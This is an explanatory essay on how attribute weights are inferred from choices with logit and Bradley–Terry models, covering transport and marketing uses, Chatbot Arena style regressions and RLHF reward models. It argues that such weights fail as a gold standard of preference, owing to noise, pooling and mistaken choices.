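# Why weights inferred from choices are not a gold standard of preference

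## How attribute weights are inferred from choices

When people choose between options that differ in several ways, an analyst can infer from their choices how much each difference counted. An *attribute* is a property on which the options differ, such as price, accuracy or length. An *inferred weight* is the coefficient on an attribute in a statistical model fitted to the choices. The larger the weight, the more an improvement on that attribute raises the chance that people pick the option. Transport planners estimate such weights to forecast who will ride a new train line, and market researchers estimate them to decide which features a product should have. AI developers fit a closely related model when they train language models on human comparisons.

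Because the weights come from what people did, researchers often treat them as a gold standard for judging other measures, particularly what people say about their own preferences. Inferring weights from choices rests on several premises, which are easiest to see in a case small enough to compute by hand.

### A weighted sum plus noise

Suppose a user puts a question to an AI system and gets two answers. A panel grades each answer from 0 to 5 on accuracy and on brevity. Answer A gets 4 for accuracy and 2 for brevity; answer B gets 3 for each. So A is one unit better on accuracy and one unit worse on brevity. Suppose too that accuracy has a weight of 1.2 and brevity a weight of 0.4. (The numbers are invented.) Each answer then has a total:

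V = 1.2 × accuracy + 0.4 × brevity

The total is 4.8 + 0.8 = 5.6 for A and 3.6 + 1.2 = 4.8 for B. Economists call a total like this *utility*, meaning only a number that is higher for options people are more likely to choose.

People don't always pick A, as they would if utility alone determined their choices. The model therefore adds a random term to each option's total, U = V + noise, and has the chooser take the option with the highest U. B is chosen whenever its random term exceeds A's by more than 0.8.

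The economist Daniel McFadden turned this idea, the *random utility model*, into a practical tool in the early 1970s. The central paper, *Conditional Logit Analysis of Qualitative Choice Behavior* (1972), first circulated as a working paper, and the research earned McFadden a share of the 2000 Nobel prize in economics. The psychologist Louis Thurstone had already proposed a random utility model of comparative judgement in 1927, and another psychologist, Duncan Luce, had derived a closely related formula from axioms in 1959.

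The two disciplines interpret the noise differently, according to the Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences' *The Scientific Contributions of James Heckman and Daniel McFadden* (2000). The psychologists treat choice itself as random, so the same person may pick A today and B tomorrow. McFadden treated each person's choice as fully determined and attributed the randomness to differences between people that the analyst's data do not record. However, McFadden's *Quantal Choice Analysis* (1976) points out that one person drawing new tastes on every occasion is formally equivalent to many people with fixed tastes whom the experimenter samples at random. A probability of 0.69 for answer A can describe one reader who picks A on 69 occasions out of 100, or 100 readers of whom 69 would always pick A.

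### The logit formula

To get from utilities to probabilities the analyst has to say what the noise looks like. The usual choice is the Gumbel distribution, a lopsided bell curve with a longer tail on the right, drawn independently for each option. The difference between two independent Gumbel draws follows another well-known curve, the logistic, and from there the probability of each choice comes out in closed form. This is the *logit model*:

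P(A) = exp(V(A)) / [exp(V(A)) + exp(V(B)) + … ]

with one term in the denominator for every option on offer. The function exp(V) is the number e, about 2.718, raised to the power V. McFadden showed that, among noise terms that are independent and alike across options, the Gumbel is the only one that leads to this formula (the 1976 survey calls it the Weibull, an older name). Normally distributed noise gives a different model, the probit. In 1976 the probit was impractical to compute for more than four options, which goes some way to explain why the logit became the workhorse.

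With just two options the formula shrinks to

P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(V(A) − V(B))))

and in this form it is the *Bradley–Terry model*, after a 1952 paper by Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry on paired comparisons. In its plainest version each item has a single score and no attributes at all, as when a statistician rates sports teams from their wins and losses. An analyst who wants attribute weights replaces the single score with a weighted sum.

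For the two answers the utility gap is 5.6 − 4.8 = 0.8, and 1 / (1 + exp(−0.8)) is 0.69. People choose the more accurate, longer answer 69 times in 100. The same weights give a prediction for any other pair:

| Answer A compared with answer B | Utility gap | Probability of choosing A |
|---|---|---|
| One unit more accurate, equally brief | 1.2 | 0.77 |
| Equally accurate, one unit briefer | 0.4 | 0.60 |
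| One unit more accurate, one unit less brief | 0.8 | 0.69 |
| One unit more accurate, one unit briefer | 1.6 | 0.83 |
| One unit more accurate, three units less brief | 0 | 0.50 |

In the last row, three units of brevity exactly offset one unit of accuracy, because 1.2 divided by 0.4 is 3. This quotient of the two weights, called the *trade-off ratio*, is the amount of one attribute that makes up for one unit of the other. It is easier to interpret than either weight alone, because the size of a single weight also depends on how noisy the choices are.

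The probability depends only on the gap between the two totals. If both answers gained a point of accuracy, both totals would rise by 1.2 and the probability would stay at 0.69. Adding a third answer also leaves the odds of A against B unchanged. Suppose answer C scores 2 on accuracy and 5 on brevity, for a total of 4.4. The probabilities become 0.57 for A, 0.26 for B and 0.17 for C, and the odds of A against B are still 2.2 to 1. Economists call this property *independence of irrelevant alternatives*. If it holds, an analyst can learn the weights from pairs alone and apply them to larger menus.

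### From choices back to weights

So far we have calculated choice probabilities from known weights, but an analyst starts with the choices and has to infer the weights.

Suppose 1,000 people each compare two answers, one a unit more accurate but a unit less brief than the other, and 690 choose the more accurate one. The odds are 690 to 310, and their natural logarithm is 0.80. In the logit model the log-odds equal the utility gap, so the accuracy weight minus the brevity weight is 0.8. Many pairs of weights fit this result, including 1.2 and 0.4, 2.0 and 1.2, and 0.8 and 0. Now suppose another 1,000 people compare two equally accurate answers, one a unit briefer, and 599 choose the briefer one. The log-odds are 0.40, so the brevity weight is 0.4, the accuracy weight is 1.2, and the trade-off ratio is 3. To check these weights, the analyst can test whether about 832 people in 1,000 choose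 an answer that is a unit better on both attributes. People who design choice experiments vary the attributes separately from one question to the next so that they can estimate each weight.

The statistician Joseph Berkson introduced this log-odds method in 1944. It works well when many people face the same pair. In most studies, though, hardly any pair occurs twice, so analysts use *maximum likelihood* instead. They take a trial set of weights, compute the probability that the model gives to each choice people made, and add up the logarithms of those probabilities. They then adjust the weights until the sum is as high as possible.

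Suppose 69 of 100 choices on the first kind of pair are for the more accurate answer. With weights of 1.2 and 0.4, the log probabilities of the choices sum to −61.9. Equal weights for accuracy and brevity would make both answers equally likely and give −69.3, a worse fit. A computer can easily find the best-fitting weights because, as McFadden noted, the sum has a single peak in the logit model, so the search can't get stuck on a lower one.

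The estimated log-odds for one kind of pair have a margin of error of roughly 0.13 either way with a thousand choices, and about 0.4 with a hundred.

### Where analysts use the method

McFadden's first big test of the method was forecasting ridership on Bay Area Rapid Transit (BART), a rail system about to open around San Francisco in the early 1970s. The official forecast was that BART would carry about 15 percent of work trips. McFadden's team surveyed individual travellers, fitted a logit model to how they already travelled, and predicted 6.3 percent. The actual figure in 1975 was 6.2 percent. McFadden conceded in Access Magazine that the team had been right partly for the wrong reasons, since the model overestimated both people's willingness to walk to a station and their use of buses once BART was running. The method still spread, first through transport planning and then into marketing,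 finance and political science.

Its best-known form in marketing is *conjoint analysis*. Respondents choose between product descriptions that the researcher has assembled from lists of features, and the researcher infers how much they value each feature. When price is one of the attributes, the trade-off ratio can be expressed in money. Suppose the AI answers come from paid services and each extra dollar a month lowers utility by 0.3. A unit of accuracy, which adds 1.2, is then worth 1.2 / 0.3 = 4 dollars a month. Marketing courses such as Helveston's *Willingness to Pay & Market Simulation* teach this calculation as a standard step, and Carson and Czajkowski (2019) describe the ratio of coefficients as the widely used way to estimate willingness to pay. Health researchers run similar choice experiments, asking for instance which of two treatments a patient would take. Columbia Public Health's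 *Discrete Choice Model and Analysis* sets out the same linear utility and logit model, and states that the analyst assumes each person considered every option on offer.

Votes on AI answers closely resemble the worked example. On the website Chatbot Arena, visitors read two models' answers to their own prompt and vote for the better one. The site's operators, LMSYS, rank the models with a Bradley–Terry regression. In *Does style matter?* (2024), they added four style attributes to that regression and modelled each vote as depending on which two models were competing and how their answers differed in length, headers, lists and bold text. They measured each difference as a share of the two answers' combined total, because 20 words against 40 is a bigger contrast than 500 against 520. They then normalised the differences to make the weights comparable.

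The weight on length was 0.249, compared with 0.031 for lists, 0.024 for headers and 0.019 for bold text. In an otherwise even contest, one normalised unit of extra length would raise an answer's chance of winning from 50 to about 56 percent. In 2025, *Does Sentiment Matter Too?*, by Chen, Chiang and colleagues, added emojis and emotional tone to the attributes, and the weight on length fell only slightly, to 0.238.

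These voters tended to prefer longer answers, so brevity would have a negative weight here, unlike the positive 0.4 in the invented example. *Feedback Forensics* (2025) found the same tendency in three other datasets of human comparisons. It measured how strongly annotators favoured various traits, and in all three datasets the figure was positive for "more verbose" and negative for "more concise".

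### Reward models

A *reward model* is a neural network that scores an AI system's outputs. Developers use the scores to train the system or to select among its answers. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (Raheja and Pochhi, 2026) describes the usual pipeline, reinforcement learning from human feedback, in three stages. Developers first fine-tune a language model on good demonstrations. Annotators then compare pairs of responses to the same prompt, and developers train the reward model on these judgments. Finally, developers adjust the fine-tuned model to earn high scores, with a penalty for straying too far from where it started.

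The middle stage uses the same inference as the previous pages, except in how it calculates V. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (2026) describes this stage as maximum-likelihood fitting under a random utility model, usually Bradley–Terry. Nobody grades the responses for accuracy or brevity. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026) explains that developers typically take a pretrained language model and replace the layer that predicts the next word with one that outputs a single number. The network takes in the prompt and the entire response and produces a score, which is used as V.

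Say the scores are 2.0 for answer A and 1.2 for answer B. The gap is again 0.8 and the predicted probability that the annotator prefers A is again 0.69. If the annotator did prefer A, training pushes the scores slightly further apart, in proportion to 0.31, the difference between 1 and the predicted probability. If the annotator preferred B, training pushes the scores in the opposite direction, in proportion to 0.69, which is more than twice as strong. After enough comparisons, the predicted win rates match the human ones.

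A reward model's weights on attributes such as accuracy are therefore implicit, spread over millions or billions of internal parameters, and researchers have to estimate them. The simplest way is to have the model score a large number of answers, measure the attributes of each, and use regression to find the weights that best reproduce the scores. If the model had learned to treat answers exactly as in the worked example, the regression would return weights of 1.2 and 0.4.

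Another way is to edit an answer along one attribute, for instance by making it clearer, and see how much the score changes. *RewardExplainer* (2026) starts instead from concrete differences between high-scoring and low-scoring answers, then adds and removes each candidate feature to confirm that the score changes. Researchers can also look inside the network. *Interpretable Reward Model via Sparse Autoencoder* (2025) splits the network's internal activity into many readable features, each with its own weight in the final scoring layer. One feature, which is active on passages that offer guidance and support, has a positive weight.

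### Inferred weights and stated importance

A more direct way to learn what people value is to ask them. *Stated importance* is how much a person says an attribute matters to them, typically on a rating scale. *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards* (Chen, Zheng and Zhu, 2026) reports both stated importance and inferred weights for the same 1,396 people. Before talking to any AI model, the participants rated from 0 to 100 how important it was that a model be factual, helpful, creative and so on; helpfulness averaged 89.6 and reflecting the participant's own values 54.2. They then scored 29,347 responses from 21 models, and the researchers inferred weights from those scores by regression. The largest weight was for length, which the survey had not asked about. Among responses to the same prompt, an increase of one standard deviation in length was associated with a score 5.56 points higher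 out of 100. The two measures are different kinds of number. Rating accuracy at 90 and brevity at 30 does not mean that three units of brevity make up for one of accuracy, because an importance rating is not expressed in units of either attribute. Psychologists nonetheless routinely compare the weights people report with the weights inferred from their judgements to test how well people understand their own preferences, and they treat the inferred weights as the correct ones.

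## What a gold standard of preference would require

A *gold standard* is a measure accurate enough that researchers judge other measures by their agreement with it. In medicine, a biopsy is often the gold standard for judging a scan. When the two disagree about a tumour, doctors conclude that the scan was wrong, because they have separate reasons for trusting the biopsy. Anyone who uses inferred weights to judge whether people's statements about their preferences are right also needs separate reasons for trusting the weights.

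### What the weights might be a standard for

Suppose a user asks about a medicine, gets two answers, and picks the longer one because it looks thorough. That answer gives the wrong dose, but the user doesn't notice. An analyst who fits a model to many choices like this will find a large weight on length and a small one on accuracy. To check whether those weights are right, the analyst would need a gold standard to compare them with.

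The weights may well be a gold standard for predicting the user's next choice. The user will probably pick the longer answer again tomorrow, and the analyst can check the model's predictions against choices held back from the fitting. But the weights are badly wrong about what the user would choose if informed and attentive, since a user who had spotted the dose would have picked the other answer. What the user endorses or benefits from is a further question, because someone who knows exactly what is on offer may keep picking flattering answers over blunt ones and wish they didn't.

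Accurate prediction is the easiest of these requirements to demonstrate, but it is weak evidence that the weights meet the others. It doesn't even guarantee that the weights describe the choices correctly. McFadden's forecast for BART, for example, was right partly for the wrong reasons.

### The case for trusting choices

The best-known defence of choices as evidence of preference comes from the economist Paul Samuelson, who in 1938 proposed basing the theory of consumer demand on purchases instead of feelings of satisfaction, which nobody can observe. If a shopper buys one bundle of goods when another was affordable, the purchase reveals a preference for the bundle bought, and a consistent shopper will not buy the rejected bundle on another day when both are affordable. Economists call this condition the weak axiom of revealed preference, and they can check it against sales records without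 asking the shopper anything.

Bernheim and Rangel (2008), in *Beyond Revealed Preference*, describe two possible reasons to rely on such a shopper's choices. The choices may reveal the shopper's objectives, or they may deserve respect simply "because they are choices". Bernheim and Rangel base their own theory on the second reason. Around the same time, the economists Faruk Gul and Wolfgang Pesendorfer likewise denied that economics needs any account of the chooser's mind. Bernheim has also argued that defining welfare as well-being instead raises serious conceptual difficulties, whether economists try to infer well-being from choices or measure it directly.

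A gold standard of preference has to measure something beyond the choices themselves. The view that choices matter only as choices is a respectable position about policy, but it leaves nothing for such a standard to measure. Anyone who holds that inferred weights show what people really value, and that people's own statements get it wrong, has to believe that choices reveal objectives.

A more everyday argument for choices is that they have consequences. A shopper who buys the wrong laptop is stuck with it, while a survey respondent can rate every feature as highly important and lose nothing. Choices also force people to give something up. This is a good argument for weights inferred from purchases or commuting, but a much weaker one for weights from conjoint surveys, where respondents usually choose among imaginary products, or from Chatbot Arena votes, where a careless visitor faces no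 consequences.

The most influential argument against trusting self-reports comes from psychology. Nisbett and Wilson (1977), in *Telling More Than We Can Know*, laid out four identical pairs of nylon stockings and asked 52 passers-by which pair was the best quality. People chose the right-most pair almost four times as often as the left-most. Nobody mentioned position as a reason, and when the researchers asked about it directly, nearly everyone denied it had mattered.

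Nisbett and Wilson also describe an experiment in which women read a job applicant's file. The researchers varied five details, including whether the applicant was attractive and whether she had spilled coffee over the interviewer's desk. The readers' reports of what had swayed them correlated 0.94 with the details' measured effects for judgements of the applicant's intelligence, but −0.31 for judgements of how much they liked her. Other people, who guessed how such details would affect them without seeing a file, were about as accurate as the readers on both judgements. Nisbett and Wilson concluded that people explain their judgements with common theories about what influences judgements, and are right when the theory happens to be right.

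These are serious results, but the stocking study also shows that an inferred weight can belong to something nobody cares about. A model fitted to those 52 choices would give a large weight to being on the right. That weight would correctly describe what influenced the choices, and the shoppers' denials that position had affected them would be false. But it would badly misrepresent what they value in stockings, and the shoppers, who said that position doesn't matter, would be closer to the truth.

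### How well people know their own weights

In 1971 the psychologists Paul Slovic and Sarah Lichtenstein reviewed studies that compared stated and inferred weights. Most of the participants were clinical psychologists diagnosing patients or stockbrokers assessing shares. Slovic and Lichtenstein concluded that self-insight was poor, with "serious discrepancies" in every study that allowed the comparison. But they called the stated weights subjective and the regression weights objective, which assumes that the regression weights are the correct ones. Nisbett and Wilson, who were themselves skeptical of introspection, called the verdict fair but were struck that almost all of the studies had found at least some correspondence. They attributed it to training, since clinicians and brokers learn explicit rules about what should count.

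Some of people's apparent ignorance of their own weights depended on how they were tested. In 1989 the psychologists Reilly and Doherty showed students sets of inferred weights, their own among other people's, and asked them to find their own. Many could, including some who had done poorly when asked to write their weights down. *Measuring Doctors' Self-insight into their Treatment Decisions* reports a similar test with 32 British family doctors. The doctors were no better or worse at recognising the prescribing policies they had stated than those the researchers had inferred statistically from their decisions.

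That doesn't show that the self-reports are accurate. In an earlier study of doctors' decisions, *Judgement Analysis of Patient Management*, Harries (1995) found that doctors tended to overrate the importance of certain pieces of information. Harries checked whether the linear model had created the discrepancy and found that it had not. The doctors' self-reports reflected the information they chose to look at more than the information that went on to affect their decisions. Plausibly, people remember what they looked up and assume they used it.

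*Introspective access to value-based multi-attribute choice processes*, by Morris, Carlson and colleagues, is the most thorough recent test. Each participant made 100 choices between two homes to rent, or two films, described by nine attributes, and then reported how much each attribute had counted. Earlier researchers had assumed that everyone adds up weighted attributes. Morris and colleagues also fitted simpler strategies, such as deciding on a single attribute, and found that only about 40 percent of participants used the full weighted sum.

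When the analysis took each person's strategy into account, the average correlation between a person's reported and inferred weights was 0.80 and 0.86 in the two studies of homes and 0.57 for films. Excluding participants who used a single attribute, whose weights were easy to report, lowered these figures only to 0.75, 0.82 and 0.52. When 147 decision scientists predicted the result for homes, their average guess was 0.44, and only three guessed as high as 0.80. Morris and colleagues also showed each participant's choices to an outside observer and paid the observer for accuracy. The observers' correlations were lower by 0.17 for homes and 0.25 for films, so the choosers knew something about their own choices that observers could not work out. In the job-applicant experiment, outsiders had done as well as the participants.

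Tables of nine labelled attributes are an easy case, and people may know less about what sways them when nobody has labelled the attributes. The figures also depend on how well the model recovers the weights. In a thesis on food choice, Farber (2026) compared the top attribute inferred from people's choices with the one they ranked first, and found a match for only 12.9 percent of 471 participants. With nine attributes, guessing would give about 11 percent. But each person made only 27 choices. Morris and colleagues used 100 because simulations of their own task showed that estimating an individual's weights accurately required a large number. Farber's participants may not have known what drove their choices, or 27 choices may have been too few to identify it.

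A low correlation doesn't show which of those explanations is right, because it looks the same whichever measure is wrong. Suppose people's reports were perfect, but the errors in the inferred weights varied as much as the true weights do. The correlation would be only about 0.71, and a researcher who took the inferred weights as the truth would conclude that people have imperfect self-insight. To find out which measure is wrong, the researcher needs separate evidence about each. For the inferred weights, that means examining the assumptions used to infer them.

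### The argument from choices to values

The step from "these weights fit the choices" to "these weights are what the person values" needs at least seven premises:

1. Choices are equally noisy across the people and situations that the analyst compares.
2. The weight on an attribute does not depend on which options are on offer.
3. The chooser took in every option and attribute that the model includes.
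4. The chooser traded attributes off, so that enough of one could make up for a lack of another.
5. The weights would be the same if the analyst had asked in another way, for example for a rating or a price instead of a choice. (Many psychologists doubt this, because they think people construct preferences while answering.)
6. The analyst measured every attribute that mattered, or at least every one that tends to occur together with those in the model. (The survey of 1,396 people described above, for example, left out length.)
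7. The choice was not a mistake. Apart from random noise, the chooser picked what best served their own aims.

Predicting choices requires far fewer of these premises. If future users will see similar pairs of answers on the same screen, the weights may still predict their votes even when half the premises are false. The premises are needed when someone uses the weights to say what people would choose under better conditions, or to overrule what people say about themselves. Even if all seven hold, the weights may not show what benefits people, since a person can have aims that do them no good.

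The following sections test premises 1 to 6, which analysts can check at least partly by collecting more choices, for instance after adding an option or changing the question. But more choices of the same kind will not settle premise 7.

### Whether the choice was a mistake

People's choices depend on what they believe as well as what they want. The philosopher Daniel Hausman illustrates this with Romeo, who takes poison because he believes that Juliet is dead. Romeo chose death when he could have lived with Juliet, but his choice doesn't show that he preferred death to a life with her. Similarly, the user who picked the answer with the wrong dose did not prefer wrong doses.

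Beliefs can also be inferred from choices, but only with an added assumption. The statistician Leonard Savage proved in 1954 that if a person's choices among bets are consistent enough, they determine both the probabilities the person assigns to events and the values the person places on outcomes. His proof assumes that a prize is worth the same whichever event delivers it. Without some assumption of this sort, different combinations of beliefs and values can explain the same choices.

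The economists Botond Kőszegi and Matthew Rabin pointed out that because people make mistakes, choices alone cannot identify preferences. For example, a gambler who has just seen five tails in a row might accept worse odds to bet on heads. The gambler may mistakenly think that heads is due, or may know the odds and enjoy backing heads after a run of tails. But if we assume that the gambler cares only about money, the bet reveals a mistake, and the odds given up show how large it is. Kőszegi and Rabin wanted economists to use such assumptions openly, so that behaviour can reveal errors as well as preferences. Assumptions as safe as this one are hard to find. Most people do bet for money, but there is no equally safe assumption about whether a reader wants a long answer.

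In the 1970s, the economist and philosopher Amartya Sen added that people sometimes choose against their own inclination or interest, out of commitment to others or respect for a rule. A guest who takes the smaller slice of cake may be fully informed and still prefer the larger one. Economists can still treat the choice as revealing a preference if they redescribe the option as "a small slice, taken politely". But Bernheim and Rangel point out that if every feature of a decision becomes part of the option, no option ever appears in two decisions, so choices made in one situation offer no guidance about any other.

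#### Any values can fit any behaviour

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, generalised the gambler's ambiguity. They split a person into a reward function, which assigns a value to each action in each situation, and a *planner*, which turns the reward function into behaviour and contains all of the person's rationality and bias. An observer sees only the behaviour. For any behaviour and any reward function, some planner turns that reward function into that behaviour. To prove this, they choose the planner that produces the observed behaviour whatever the rewards are.

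In the worked example, a user with weights of 1.2 on accuracy and 0.4 on brevity, who tends to pick the answer with the higher total, chooses answer A 69 percent of the time. A second user, with weights of −1.2 and −0.4, who tends to pick the answer with the *lower* total, also chooses A 69 percent of the time. The second user dislikes accuracy but systematically acts against that dislike. The two users behave identically on every possible pair of answers, so no number of comparisons can distinguish them.

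Armstrong and Mindermann's main contribution is to argue that we can't rule out the second story by preferring the simplest theory that fits the data, as scientists usually do. They measure complexity by the length of the shortest computer program that generates the reward function and the planner. Reversing both adds almost nothing to the program, so the opposite values are about as simple as the real ones. Some absurd accounts are simpler still, such as that the person wants nothing and merely follows a fixed rule, or that the person is perfectly rational and wants to do exactly what they did. A realistic account has to be longer because it must include how strong each bias is and where it operates, for example why an irrelevant number shifts what people will pay for chocolate more than what they will pay for wine.

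Parts of this argument are less rigorous than the one-line proof. The length of a program depends on the programming language, and Armstrong and Mindermann only conjecture that realistic accounts are more complex, supporting this with qualitative arguments. A stronger objection is that people regularly infer each other's wants and mistakes, and often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann accept this. They argue that people can do so because they share assumptions about what humans tend to want and how they tend to go wrong. They call these *normative assumptions* and say they cannot come from observing behaviour alone, but think a few of them plus plenty of data might be enough.

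Attribute weights have a smaller ambiguity that is harder to dismiss than the possibility that users secretly hate accuracy. The positive weight on length in Chatbot Arena votes fits voters who like long answers and voters who want thorough answers but mistake length for thoroughness equally well. The logit model cannot separate the two because it makes a normative assumption of its own, that people choose the option with the highest total and depart from it only at random. It therefore treats a systematic mistake as something people value.

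#### Respecting choices without looking behind them

Bernheim and Rangel avoid the problem by giving up the search for underlying values. Roughly, their criterion ranks one option as better for a person than another if the person never chooses the other when both are available. Suppose a reader always gives accuracy a weight of 1.2, but gives brevity 0.4 normally and 1.4 when the screen displays a word count. Ignoring noise, an answer that is one unit more accurate and one unit less brief than its rival wins by 0.8 without the word count and loses by 0.2 with it, so the criterion does not rank the two. An answer that is two units more accurate and one unit less brief wins by 2.0 without the word count and by 1.0 with it, so the criterion ranks it as better. Bernheim and Rangel prove that any criterion that ranks more options must sometimes overrule a choice. They also show that when inconsistencies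 are small, the results come close to those of standard economics.

The criterion's weakness is that it cannot rank options when choices conflict a great deal, and noise causes conflict. If the 69 percent for answer A comes from many readers with fixed tastes, each of them has a clear ranking, but if it comes from one changeable reader, the criterion, read literally, does not rank A and B.

Bernheim and Rangel propose leaving out choices that people made while misperceiving their options. They call such a choice a mistake if it contradicts the person's other, unsuspect choices. For example, American visitors to Britain sometimes step into the road after looking only to the left, although they know that the traffic comes from the right. Bernheim and Rangel would set those steps aside and look at what the same people do when they are paying attention to the traffic. But an analyst needs evidence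 other than choices to know which choices to set aside. Bernheim and Rangel suggest brain scans, tests of what the person knew, and the person's own report of having overlooked or misunderstood something. So the analyst can use self-reports, which inferred weights were meant to correct, to help decide which choices to infer the weights from.

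## Noise in choices and the size of weights

The logit model measures weights relative to noise, which is everything that affects choices but that the analyst hasn't recorded, including haste, tiredness and misreading. A weight of 2 on accuracy means that a unit of accuracy affects someone's choices a lot compared with this noise. People who choose more erratically therefore get smaller weights on every attribute, and nobody can tell from the weights alone whether they care less or are just less consistent. Premise 1 rules out this problem by assuming that choices are equally noisy across the people and situations the analyst compares.

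### Why the choices reveal only a product

In the formulas so far, the noise had a fixed size. To let it vary, write β for a person's true weights and α for the *scale*, which is larger when choices are less noisy. The utility of an answer is then

U = V + noise / α, where V = β₁ × accuracy + β₂ × brevity

Multiplying every option's utility by α doesn't change which option comes out highest, so a person with utility αV + noise would make exactly the same choices. That is the ordinary logit model with αV in place of V:

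P(A) = exp(αV(A)) / [exp(αV(A)) + exp(αV(B)) + … ]

Since αV = αβ₁ × accuracy + αβ₂ × brevity, the scale α always appears multiplied by a weight. The analyst can estimate the products θ₁ = αβ₁ and θ₂ = αβ₂, but more choices will not separate either product into its two factors. Textbooks often say that the model sets α to 1. In *Can scale and coefficient heterogeneity be separated in random coefficients models?*, the transport researchers Hess and Rose point out that this is another way of saying that analysts estimate only the product. Machine-learning researchers usually work with the inverse of scale, 1/α, which they call *temperature*.

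Here are two readers who value accuracy and brevity identically, although the second chooses twice as noisily:

| | Steady reader | Noisy reader |
|---|---|---|
| True weights on accuracy and brevity | 2 and 1 | 2 and 1 |
| Scale | 1 | 0.5 |
| Chance of choosing an answer one unit more accurate | 0.88 | 0.73 |
| Chance of choosing an answer one unit briefer | 0.73 | 0.62 |
| Fitted weights | 2 and 1 | 1 and 0.5 |
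| Trade-off ratio | 2 | 2 |

The fitted weights make the noisy reader seem to care half as much about everything. The trade-off ratio is still correct for both readers, because α cancels when a reader's fitted weight for accuracy is divided by the one for brevity. Regardless of noise, each reader is equally likely to choose either answer when one is a unit more accurate and the other is two units briefer.

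The trade-off ratio is reliable only if the noise stays constant across questions. In the first worked example, the analyst recovered weights of 1.2 for accuracy and 0.4 for brevity. The analyst used some pairs that differed only in brevity and some mixed pairs in which the more accurate answer was also longer. Judging accuracy takes more effort than noticing length, so suppose the scale is 1 for the brevity pairs and 0.5 for the mixed pairs. The brevity pairs still give a weight of 0.4. In the mixed pairs, the true utility gap of 0.8 produces log-odds of 0.4, so the analyst infers an accuracy weight of 0.8. The ratio comes out as 2 instead of 3, and accuracy looks less valuable only because it is harder to judge.

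### Pooling people who differ

Most datasets contain too few choices per person to fit each person separately, so analysts pool them. Suppose two readers have opposite tastes for length. The first has a true weight of +1 and a scale of 2, and the second has a true weight of −1 and a scale of 0.5. When one answer is a unit longer, the first reader chooses it with probability 0.88 and the second with probability 0.38. The average is 0.63, which corresponds to log-odds of +0.53. The analyst therefore reports that readers like length, even though the true weights cancel out, because the first reader chooses more consistently and so has more influence on the average.

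The pooled weight also depends on how far apart the answers are. If they differ by two units, the average probability is again 0.63, which gives a weight of about 0.26 per unit. For very small differences, the weight approaches 0.75. Two analysts studying the same two readers could therefore report weights that differ almost threefold if one used answers that differed more.

Pooling readers with different scales also distorts trade-off ratios. Suppose one reader cares only about accuracy and the other only about brevity, equally strongly, with scales of 2 and 0.5 as before. For small differences, the pooled weights are about 1 and 0.25, so a unit of accuracy appears to be worth four units of brevity. Dividing one weight by the other removes a scale that everyone shares, but it doesn't correct for the first reader counting more in the average.

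The example with opposite tastes assumes that both tastes are equally strong, which the choices can't confirm. The same choices fit equally well with two equally noisy readers, one of whom likes length four times as much as the other dislikes it. A positive average would then be a fair summary of how much length matters to the pair. Telling whether the pooled weight is biased therefore requires comparing the strength of different people's tastes, using evidence other than their choices.

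### Comparing two groups

For a long time, many researchers compared weights across datasets without accounting for differences in noise. Swait and Louviere (1993), in *The Role of the Scale Parameter in the Estimation and Comparison*, warned marketing researchers that two datasets with unequal noise will yield different estimated weights even when the true weights are identical. They proposed a test that needs only ordinary logit software. The analyst fits the two datasets separately, then together, using the same weights for both but a free multiplier for the relative scale of one. If the joint model fits nearly as well as the separate ones, the datasets may differ only in noise. The analyst can then test whether the multiplier differs from 1.

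The test checks whether one set of weights is proportional to the other, and weights near zero can easily pass as proportional to larger ones. Davis, Burton and Kragt (2016) demonstrated this problem in *Discrete choice models* with a survey of 318 people about ways to compensate for damage to marine wildlife. They separated out 68 respondents who seemed to have chosen at random. A joint model with equal weights and equal noise fitted badly, with a test statistic of 209 against a threshold of about 11. When the model allowed one group's weights to be a multiple of the other's, the statistic fell to 8.3, below the threshold of 9.5, so the test did not reject the hypothesis that both groups had the same preferences. But the multiplier for the 68 was about 0.00000002, and multiplying any weights by a number that close to zero will make them match those of random choosers.

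Davis and colleagues acknowledge that any competent analyst would notice a multiplier like that, so they also simulated a subtler case. The first group had 5,000 people who each made one choice and cared about four attributes. The 5,000 people in the second group were noisier and cared about only two. The test detected no difference in preferences (p = 0.9995), and the second group's multiplier was an unremarkable 0.32. All four of the joint model's weights are statistically significant (too far from zero to put down to chance) when reported on the first group's scale, but only two are on the second group's scale. Both sets of weights describe the same model and predict the same choices, but an analyst who reported only the first set would attribute to the noisier group two preferences it doesn't have.

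Davis and colleagues found the same thing in a real survey, in which 52 members of Chilean fishing organisations chose the most and least important reasons for not monitoring their fishing grounds. The fitted model classed about a quarter of them as consistent in their choices and the rest as erratic. Three of the six weights were significant on the scale of the consistent group's "most important" choices, but none were on the scale of the erratic group's "least important" choices.

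Multiplying a weight and its margin of error by the same known number cannot change the weight's significance. Changes in significance come from uncertainty about the multiplier, which widens the margins of error for every group except the one whose scale the analyst has fixed at 1. Davis and colleagues therefore sensibly recommend reporting each group's scale and rescaled weights, but a non-significant weight still doesn't show that a group is indifferent. They knew that two of the weights in their simulation were zero because they had set them, whereas the Chilean respondents may have had either no opinion about most of the reasons or opinions that the noise concealed.

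### Can a model separate noise from taste?

Comparing groups requires knowing who belongs to which group. A more ambitious approach lets every person have a different scale and estimates how widely scales vary. Fiebig, Keane and colleagues (2007), in *The Generalized Multinomial Logit Model*, tried this on ten choice experiments about medical tests, mobile phones, pizza delivery, holidays and charge cards. They compared three models of how people differ. The usual model let each weight follow a bell curve across the population. The second let people differ only in scale, so that all of a person's weights rose or fell together, and the third allowed both kinds of variation.

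The main measure used to compare the models was the Bayesian information criterion, which rewards fit and penalises extra parameters. A model with varying scale scored best on all ten datasets. On seven it was the combined model, and on the other three it was a simpler one in which scale multiplied every attribute weight and only people's general leaning towards an option varied separately. For mobile phones, the simpler model, with 17 parameters, beat the bell-curve model, which had 45. In an experiment on genetic testing, the combined model put the weights of a person at the 90th percentile of scale 57 percent above the average and those of a person at the 10th percentile 46 percent below it, a nearly threefold difference.

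In the pizza data, the bell curves missed people at two extremes. Of the 328 people, who each made 32 choices, 24 always took the pizza with fresh ingredients and 27 always took the cheaper one. Other people's choices bore so little relation to the attributes that treating each choice as a coin toss often predicted them better than the bell-curve model did. Fiebig and colleagues took these extremes as evidence that some people choose much more noisily than others. Letting scale vary between people accounted for more of the improvement in fit for medical tests and phones than for pizza, holidays and charge cards, so they suggested, as a preliminary idea, that people may differ more in noise when the options are complicated.

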